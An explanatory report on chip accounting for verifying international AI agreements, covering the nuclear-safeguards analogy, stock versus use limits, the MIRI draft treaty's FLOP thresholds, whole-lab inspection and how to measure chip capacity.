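# Accounting for AI Chips to Verify International Agreements

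## What chip accounting is and what it borrows from nuclear safeguards

Chip accounting is a proposed way of checking whether states comply with international limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Each state in an agreement would declare how many AI chips it holds and where they are, report later additions and removals, and let inspectors verify its reports. It is modeled on nuclear safeguards, under which most of the world's states have kept accounts of their uranium and plutonium for international inspectors since the 1970s. No such agreement for chips is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

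Suppose two rival states agree to cap the computing power each may hold, or to stop training the largest models for some years. Each gives something up, and benefits only if the other does the same. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), one reason states may refuse limits on AI is that one-sided restraint could leave the honest party at a strategic disadvantage. Each state therefore needs to know roughly how many chips its rival has, and above all that the rival keeps no large stock outside the agreement.

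An AI chip is a processor built or mainly used for training and running large AI models, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Researchers measure computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Since chips differ greatly in speed, researchers often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. An H100 sold for around $30,000 and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

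Ten thousand H100s have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, they complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks, and above that level the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of a site with that many chips at about 10 megawatts. It also cites a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from Epoch AI, a research group, so a hidden stock of ten thousand would be about one chip in two thousand.

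Baker and colleagues compared chips with other inputs to AI that states could try to count: training data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. For each, they asked how narrowly it serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Data and algorithms fit on a few storage drives. Electricity has a large physical footprint but many other uses. High-end chips take up more space than data and algorithms and have fewer other uses than electricity, so inspectors can track them with less intrusion into unrelated business.

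### How inspectors check a nuclear account

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the system the chip proposals copy. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. These agreements follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, in which the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere".

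Nuclear accounting starts with the state's own records. Iran's agreement with the IAEA, for instance, requires the government to set up and maintain a system to account for and control nuclear material. Plant operators measure and log what they hold, and the government reports the quantities and locations to the agency. The agreement divides the nuclear industry into material balance areas, which are zones with boundaries clear enough to record whatever crosses them. The state also gives the agency the design of each plant so that inspectors can plan their visits and look for rooms or pipes missing from the drawings.

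Inspectors then check the reports, mostly by simple methods. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), they look, count, use tape measures and tip cans of material to judge their weight. Radiation detectors and laboratory samples help them find subtler cheating, such as the removal of a little material from many cans. For material in storage, they install cameras and seals that show tampering. If these show that nobody has touched a container, inspectors can rely on last year's figure instead of measuring again. They choose what to examine partly at random, so a cheater can't be sure that any particular item will escape inspection. Under the IAEA model text, they should also concentrate on the stages of production that yield material readily usable in weapons. The agency carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020.

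Chip accounting relies on declarations from the state under suspicion. Baker argues that these are useful because they force a dishonest state to lie in detail. A rival must know about most of a state's sites to prove a national total false, but if the state has to give a figure for every site, a visit to one of them can expose the lie.

Four terms from this practice recur throughout the chip proposals. A declaration is *correct* if what it lists is there, and *complete* if it lists everything it should. A *material balance* compares the opening stock, plus additions and minus removals, with the stock inspectors find at the end of the period. A plant that began the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 40 and shipped 60 should hold 480. If inspectors find 477, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Whether that matters depends on the *significant quantity*, the smallest missing amount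 that could make a serious violation possible, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

It is much easier to verify that a state's declaration is correct than that it is complete. Inspectors can visit the places on a list, but the list doesn't help them find places the state left off. Comprehensive agreements on their own give the IAEA little power to search for undeclared sites, so from 1997 the agency offered states an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to many more places at short notice. Even so, the agency often can't conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. According to figures from the early 2020s published by Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, it reached that conclusion for 72 countries. For 60 others it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed, and for 45 more, which had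 no Additional Protocol in force, its conclusion covered only what they had declared.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Baker, whose study remains the most detailed comparison of the two fields, finds several similarities. Uranium and AI chips both have legitimate as well as dangerous uses, so possession alone does not prove a violation. Both involve private companies as well as governments, and inspectors of either must work around secrets that the host has good reason to protect. In both cases, the violator may be a powerful state with much to gain from cheating, and verified accounts of a physical item can help to catch it.

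Chips are in some respects easier to count than nuclear material. They are discrete items, so a chip ledger ought to balance exactly, and any gap points to a clerical mistake, a loss or a diversion. Uranium and plutonium often come as powders, liquids and gases, and every measurement of them carries an error. The chip industry is also far more concentrated than uranium mining and processing. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. A treaty body could record most new chips as they are made by monitoring a handful of factories.

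Hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. A running data centre gives off heat and needs visible cooling equipment, but this evidence ends when the operator switches the machines off, and chips stored in a warehouse emit nothing. Smaller sites also produce less evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. An installation of around 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

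Another difference is that plutonium hidden today will still make a bomb in a century, whereas a hidden chip falls behind newer models within a few years. Baker therefore suggests that states could keep old chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete, instead of having inspectors witness their destruction. However, better algorithms partly offset the chips' decline by reducing the computation needed for a given capability. The number of chips that matters would therefore need regular revision, while physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

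The analogy with nuclear safeguards fails most seriously on misuse. To turn civilian nuclear material into a weapon, a state generally has to divert it or process it further, and either step should show up in the accounts. A chip can switch from training a permitted model to training a forbidden one without leaving its rack, and the accounts will not change. Chip accounting can therefore confirm that a state is within a limit on how many chips it holds, but it can help verify a limit on how chips are used only by identifying the ones that someone must then monitor.

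In 2023, Baker was unsure whether inspection would be affordable, but a rough calculation in the same study suggested that direct costs would be lower than those of IAEA inspection or broadly similar, meaning less than ten times as large. The calculation assumed between 100 and 1,000 large data centres worldwide, so the result depends on what counts as large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If an agreement has to cover the smaller sites, the comparison with nuclear inspection offers little reassurance about cost.

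There is also a political mismatch, because the United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have never accepted comprehensive safeguards at home. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they offer facilities for safeguards voluntarily, and the IAEA's conclusions about them cover only material in selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for two rivals counting each other's strategic assets. Under the later ones, such as START I of 1991, each side reported the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons, including missile serial numbers, and sent its own inspectors to check the other's reports. Like chips, missiles are discrete objects with identifiers, but they numbered in the thousands and sat on military bases,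 while chips number in the millions and mostly belong to companies.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification system of each type, though those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violation. The IAEA's older system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and tips from national intelligence agencies prompted most of the investigations that followed. This record is better evidence that inspectors can count a declared stock than that they can prove nothing exists outside it.

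### How the proposals developed

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed enforcing rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips that perform them. Inspectors would need to know where those chips were. In the method Baker describes, an inspector picks identifiers at random from a data centre's chip list, the operator gives access to the corresponding chips, and the inspector confirms that each one is present.

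Baker expanded this into a full accounting system in an appendix to the nuclear study. The imagined treaty requires every advanced AI chip to carry a unique identifier, states to report the location and specification of each chip and of the machines that make them, and chips of data-centre quality to stay in approved places or in transit between them. Baker then considers how a state might cheat. It could under-report a known factory's output, hide extra machines inside it or build a secret factory. It could also divert chips from a data centre or a lorry, or pretend to have destroyed them. Baker proposes at least two checks against each route, most of them with a nuclear precedent, and adds further checks that could find the chips after they had reached a hidden site. Baker thinks some of the checks could probably detect a violation at least 90 per cent of the time, but this estimate rests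 on analogy and has not been tested on chips. Baker presents the design as evidence that such a system could work, and says it is not a policy recommendation.

Later work debated what inspectors should track. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to find and that advances in distributed training will let many small data centres act as one. They compare two ways of locating chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology but a great deal of access. Alternatively, chips could prove their location remotely, for example by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. This is less intrusive, but the chips must be secure enough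 that their owner cannot extract a chip's secret key and fake its response.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the University of Oxford, likewise treat hardware as the easiest of AI's main inputs to control, because it is physical. They deliberately assume that distributed training will work well, and so conclude that verification must extend to small data centres. They think states cannot yet verify rules on what chips in data centres compute, but probably could after some years of serious effort. Verifying what chips compute is harder than verifying how many there are.

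By November 2025, researchers had drafted treaty clauses for chip accounting. Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 at the time, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Parties would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty body had arranged certification of its destruction, so a party could not explain missing chips by claiming they had failed. The threshold is far stricter than the scale Baker and colleagues considered a few months earlier, when they limited their study to activities that use thousands of chips over several months.

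Work published in 2026 has focused more on weak points. Ansari rated the hardware mechanisms most needed for treaty verification as the least mature, and argued for the IAEA's own standard, which requires equipment to reveal tampering but not to withstand every attack. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, or finding existing chips that have escaped it. They found that the literature focuses most on misuse. In their scheme, states declare most existing chips when they join, and if every new chip comes under control after that, the search for hidden stocks is needed only at the start. They also expect that search to be the first of the three to fail as violations require less computing. Their estimate that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents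 relies, as they acknowledge, on a single open-source analysis, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide them. Related work now also covers trade controls, as in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

### Counting chips and accounting for their use

Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of how a chip count would fit with other checks. They divide verification into four tasks. An inspectorate must confirm that declared work on AI chips took place as described, that this work obeyed the rules, that declared clusters did no large undeclared work, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. A cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectorate performs worst, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

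They then describe six *layers*, each a set of similar methods that could in principle cover all four tasks without help from the others.

| Layer | Evidence about declared clusters | Safeguard against undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the code and data that a chip ran | Chips that refuse to run work that breaks the rules |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Chain-of-custody checks, or tamper-proof servers that refuse forbidden work |
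| Analog sensors | Power draw and other physical readings, with reruns of declared work | Either of the same two methods |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Reports from staff |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Spying and intercepted communications |

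Chip accounting corresponds to what Baker and colleagues call verifying the chain of custody, which is not a separate layer of verification. Inspectors check the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The method serves only the fourth task, the search for undeclared clusters. It is less technically demanding than the other methods that rely on separate devices, several of which still need substantial research. The main difficulty is accounting for the millions of chips that companies bought before anyone kept records for a treaty, although Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps trace the location and ownership of many of these retroactively. Declarations of ownership and the search for undeclared clusters are enough to verify a cap on computing power, because a cap does not restrict how the chips are used.

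Chip accounting differs from *compute accounting*, a phrase that Baker and colleagues sometimes use for their whole approach but mostly for the third task, which concerns how declared clusters are used. A declared cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its owner declares jobs that account for 5 million of them, the inspectorate will want to know whether the chips were idle for the other 2.2 million, and power meters can help to answer that. Scher and Thiergart describe the same exercise as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The calculation starts from the number of chips in the cluster, so it leaves out the hours of any chip that its owner never declared.

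## Choosing whether to limit chips or what they are used for

An agreement on AI hardware can include a stock limit, a use limit or both. A *stock limit* caps how many chips, or how much computing capacity, a state may hold. A *use limit* restricts what owners may do with their chips, for example by capping the FLOP in one training run. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a stock limit, and the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships to keep within the agreed displacement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a use limit by banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, without limiting how many weapons the United States and the Soviet Union held.

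*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites both treaties as precedents. Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting work on superintelligence until developers can do it safely. The MIRI draft mainly limits what chips are used for, but it also restricts where they may be located and allows for a cap on their production.

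### What each obligation requires of the accounts

The simplest stock limit caps a state's total holdings of AI chips. To check it, inspectors need the complete national account, a record of all AI chips the state is responsible for, measured in a common unit. Such a cap has few published advocates. Koopmanschap and Barten found production caps in two of the eight proposals they surveyed, but their list of measures does not include a cap on total holdings.

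A production cap limits the flow of new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chip-producing countries agree on quotas and divide them among their manufacturers. It compares this to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on expected legitimate use. Accounting for such a cap requires reliable figures for factory output. The cap doesn't cover chips made before the agreement, which remain in use until they wear out. In the long run, though, it also limits the world's stock. If factories make the full 2 million H100-equivalents allowed each year and a chip lasts five years, the stock settles at about 10 million. The cap doesn't determine how that stock is divided between countries, so two rival states would still have to count imports.

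An agreement can also require states to concentrate their chips in monitored sites. This leaves the number of chips unchanged, but the account must now record where each chip is and every move between sites, and inspectors can check each recorded move. The MIRI draft notes a drawback for the host state, which is that concentration would make it easier for other parties to disable its chips if it persists in violating the agreement. A version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "destroy" instead of "disable".

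Under the MIRI draft, owners must switch chips off where inspectors can't otherwise rule out forbidden work, and inspectors must keep confirming that the chips are off. Unlike destroyed chips, these stay in the account. Destruction gives other states the longest warning of a breach, because a violator would first have to make new chips. The draft suggests that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chip industry as well. But destruction also makes hidden chips more valuable. Ten thousand hidden chips would be about one in two thousand of the world's total today, but about one in twenty if states destroyed 99 per cent of that total.

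Enforcing a ceiling on training FLOP requires knowing how many operations went into a model, which no chip ledger records. The total also depends on which operations are counted. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would count data preparation and later fine-tuning along with the main training run. For a model trained on the output of a larger one, it would add the larger model's training too. Inspectors can use the chip ledger to calculate only the maximum number of operations a cluster could have performed, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours available.

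### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Developers may carry out smaller runs freely. Models that predate the agreement can stay in use, but nobody may train them further in a run of more than 10²³ FLOP.

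The rules on chips, including the requirement to keep clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities, support the rules on training. Within 120 days, each state must file a register of these clusters that lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Companies keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents generally have to move into larger facilities, where their owners can use them remotely.

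The draft sets the limit for undeclared clusters at 16 chips to fit its training thresholds. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to complete 10²² FLOP and two years to complete 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the range that calls for monitoring, but would find a banned run impractical. A hundred such clusters could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if their owner could link them efficiently. The draft therefore forbids owners from networking small clusters into a larger one or splitting up a large one to escape the rule, and it restricts research on training across scattered sites.

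MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges how uncertain its thresholds are. Because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, MIRI set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the largest existing models. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. It suggests that someone might notice a training run lasting two years, but that is a weak safeguard against a state trying to hide one.

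### How the proposed thresholds compare

Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the thresholds in the four proposals that specify any. The table below gives their figures and adds some details from the proposals, except for *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), where it relies only on Koopmanschap and Barten. The conversions into H100-equivalents assume 8-bit speed.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Training oversight above | Limits on computing speed or cluster size |
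|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of older models | 10²² FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 5,000 H100-equivalents), licence above 10¹⁷ (about 50) |
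| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban on running an AI system above 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 50,000 H100-equivalents), stricter checks on clusters from 10¹⁸ (about 500) |

Two entries in the table need qualification. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict ban in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but in their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example from regulatory proposals, where crossing it triggers closer scrutiny. Raymond Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may reflect what the team intended. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second applies to the computing one AI system uses while running, so a company could own a data centre with several times that capacity if it divided the capacity among separate systems.

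The caps in the training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, largely because they are meant to stop different things. Aguirre's cap is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. He expects it to allow some AI powerful enough to disrupt society, which he would control through regulation and legal liability. MIRI wants new models to stay below the existing frontier as a precaution. With the same type of chip and the same number of days, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes a thousand times as many chips as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so under a lower cap inspectors have to be able to find a smaller hidden stock.

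### The case for limiting the stock

Inspectors can check a limit on chip stocks by counting chips, even at a military site, without learning what the chips compute. The MIRI draft requires far more access, since foreign inspectors would read the code and examine the data for every training run of moderate size. For sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, it allows special arrangements with less physical access. The draft acknowledges that other parties might regard these arrangements as unfair.

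A stock limit also constrains a state that leaves the agreement. Under a use limit, a state keeps its chips and can start a forbidden run the same day it decides to break out. MIRI accepts this risk in its proposal to keep the services that chips provide. The proposal relies on good monitoring and a quick response by other states, and it would require a withdrawing state to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters. A government bent on breaking out might ignore that duty, but a cap on total holdings would already have limited what it could do.

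The third advantage has become more important since MIRI wrote its draft. A ceiling on training doesn't restrict *inference*, the running of models that already exist. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models didn't seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through their own work. It warned that if models became able to automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. A year later, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, AI Frontiers, 2026) treated AI systems that design their own successors as the most dangerous path and the first thing to prevent. A stock cap limits how many such systems a state can run at once, whatever they are working on. Aguirre's cap on inference speed has a similar purpose, but it requires inspectors to know which chips are running which system.

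### The case for limiting use

The main drawback of a stock limit is that it affects harmless work as much as dangerous work. A state whose holdings exceed the cap has to switch off or give up chips that may be running hospital software or a customer-service system. The MIRI draft lets existing models keep serving their users, and treats this as a reason for states to join, because only members may keep large clusters. A cap high enough to spare these services would also leave enough chips for very large training runs.

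A fixed stock of chips can also do more each year as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold annually, and adds that more recent data point to a much faster decline. At the threefold rate, a million chips could do after two years what would have taken nine million at the start.

A fixed ceiling on training FLOP loosens in the same way. A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in a little over six years. But a use limit is easier to tighten than a stock cap, because lowering the ceiling means changing a number, not retiring equipment that somebody has paid for. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the threshold at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest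 that regulators could lower the threshold when a model matches an earlier level of performance, on a broad set of tests, with less computation. The MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training, so that the threshold would need fewer revisions.

These advantages depend on immature methods for checking what chips do. The MIRI draft relies on on-site inspectors because present chips lack the security for remote monitoring. It cites an estimate that security features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. A simpler method is to connect chips with slow network cables, so that they can answer users' requests but can't exchange data fast enough for large-scale training. The MIRI draft considers this effective with the algorithms of 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more doubtful. They cite Google DeepMind research that achieved comparable training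 results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. They also note that a developer could divide one forbidden run into several smaller ones, each below the limit.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring equipment, argues that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference gives enough information to check compliance with some rules, such as a ban on using approved models for fraud or covert influence campaigns. For these rules, the monitoring system would have to keep evidence of every job, in a form that hides the job's content until inspectors select it for a check. The author expects states and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

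### Why a use limit still needs a chip count

Monitoring applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Suppose a state declares the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips, accepts perfect monitoring of all of them and hides the equivalent of another 10,000. If the agreement capped its stock at 5 million, the state would exceed the cap by only 0.2 per cent. If the agreement instead banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the state could use the hidden chips to reach that limit in about 28 hours, by MIRI's figures. A strict use limit can therefore require a more complete account of chips than a stock limit does.

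The MIRI draft rejects tracking only new chips because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. New production will soon outnumber the existing stock, but a small share of a large stock is still enough for a forbidden run. Remote monitoring doesn't remove the problem either, because an owner whose location nobody knows can decline to install the software update that would report the chips.

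Even a perfect count of chips cannot replace monitoring how they are used. A declared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete more than seventy runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the 90 days between two updates of the register, and the register would be correct both times. Counting would be enough only if a state's entire stock were too small to finish a forbidden run in a useful time. To keep a one-year run below Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a state could have no more than about 32,000 H100-equivalents, at the speed MIRI assumes. That is a tiny fraction of the world's present stock, and a cap at that level would close most of the industry in any leading country.

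### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja think that states can verify detailed use limits without waiting for new monitoring technology. They argued this in August 2026, a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. Sceptics of an agreement argue that states will reject monitoring unless it protects their secrets, and that equipment able to do this while resisting a hostile government is years away. Choussat and Khoja would give up most of the secrecy through *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

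Companies already do much of the necessary record-keeping, according to Choussat and Khoja. They log the jobs that run on their chips, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for possible violations and then question the staff involved. To restrain automated AI research, inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop the agents from starting training runs. They could also judge further training by how much more capable it makes a model.

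Inspecting the research itself can reveal that a model is improving through better methods or data, which a FLOP ceiling misses. Inspectors would also rely less on an old estimate of how much computation is dangerous. The proposal could start sooner, too, since it needs people and permissions more than new hardware.

The weak point is that opening files to inspectors would expose secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that both countries can already steal each other's secrets, because staff move between companies and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks. That may be true of many secrets, but a government whose secrets are stolen hasn't agreed to give them up, and the country with the better methods would lose more by opening its files. Their comparison with American and Soviet inspections of each other's warheads doesn't settle the matter, because those inspectors were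 checking a limit on the number of warheads and didn't read the weapons designers' correspondence.

Whole-lab inspection also covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about. To guard against hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would require the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with the computing power at declared projects, and would also check satellite images and electricity data. Choussat and Khoja are confident that this audit would show how many chips exist. Finding out who has them may be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from public data that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Sales records would identify many of the first buyers, but not everyone who later acquired the chips. If a ministry ran a secret project on chips bought through intermediaries, inspectors in the commercial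 laboratories might find no trace of it, and the best clue would be that some chips were unaccounted for.

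## Deciding which chips count and in what unit

Chip models differ so much in speed that the number of chips a state holds is a poor guide to what it can do with them. On 8-bit numbers, Huawei's Ascend 910B has about a third of the peak speed of an H100, and Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's, so one of these TPUs has the peak speed of nearly seven 910Bs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing capacity of the TPUs it shipped doubled. If an agreement capped only the number of chips, states could keep adding computing capacity by replacing slow chips with fast ones.

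Even the definition of one chip is unclear. Nvidia's B200 joins two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, while the American firm Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer. In 2025 Nvidia announced a server rack called the NVL144, after the number of dies in it, and later renamed it the NVL72, after the number of packages.

States need a unit that ranks chips by how useful they are for whatever the agreement restricts. Inspectors must be able to check a chip's score from its specifications or a simple test. The unit must also be hard to game, because manufacturers will design chips that score low but remain useful.

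### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

The two leading candidate units measure peak arithmetic performance. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. A million seventh-generation TPUs come to about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch uses "dense" rates, which exclude the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

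A number format with fewer bits is less precise but faster, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch chose 8-bit formats because developers now use them widely for both training and inference. Epoch's earlier *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) based H100-equivalents on 16-bit speed. The change makes no difference for most chips, but Google rates its older TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, so that chip now counts as 0.14 of an H100 instead of 0.28.

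The other candidate, *total processing performance* (TPP), comes from US export controls. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the rules on selling chips to China, uses this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula doubles the rate because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. If a chip can use several number formats, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.

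TPP therefore doesn't penalise the TPU v4 for lacking a fast 8-bit mode. However, it gives full credit for very short formats, which some developers may not use. Nvidia's GB300 has about 2.5 times the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is about 3.8 times as high because it is especially fast on 4-bit numbers. The value of that extra speed is uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if Nvidia could export its H200 freely, the United States would keep a 1.2- to 6.7-fold advantage over China in AI computing, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit formats.

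### What peak arithmetic leaves out

A chip's arithmetic speed is a better guide to its performance in training than in inference. To generate text, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory for every token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so the chip can hold this model and read it about 48 times a second, generating at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. Its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 tokens per second. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users with each reading of the model, but memory often remains the bottleneck.

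Nvidia exploited this difference when it designed chips for China. The US controls of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nvidia slowed the links and kept the arithmetic speed roughly unchanged. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of the resulting A800s and H800s in a year. The 2023 rule dropped the limit on link speed and tightened the limits on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. Its TPP of about 2,370 was just below 2,400, one of the rule's thresholds. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference.

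A national cap sets no per-chip threshold, but it still gives states a reason to choose chips that are more useful than their scores suggest. Under a cap of 50,000 H100e, a state could hold 50,000 H100s or about 334,000 H20s. The H20s would have eight times as much total memory bandwidth.

Links between chips also matter, because large models run on many chips at once. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposed a measure that combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives some of the results. On agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out long tasks, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100. Connecting chips of the same generation in groups of 72 rather than eight raises each chip's capacity by a factor of about 1.9. An inspector who only looked up the chip's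 model in a table would miss the effect of group size.

An inference index ranks chips better for an agreement that limits how many AI agents a state can run, but it is harder to check because the result depends on the model, the software and how quickly each user must receive an answer. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200* compares measured output per chip at three response speeds, and the GB300's advantage ranges from about 12 to 19 times. Memory can also have abrupt effects. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300's specifications are 1.5 times as good as the GB200's, but it achieves up to 2.83 times the throughput because its larger memory allows a more efficient way of dividing up the model.

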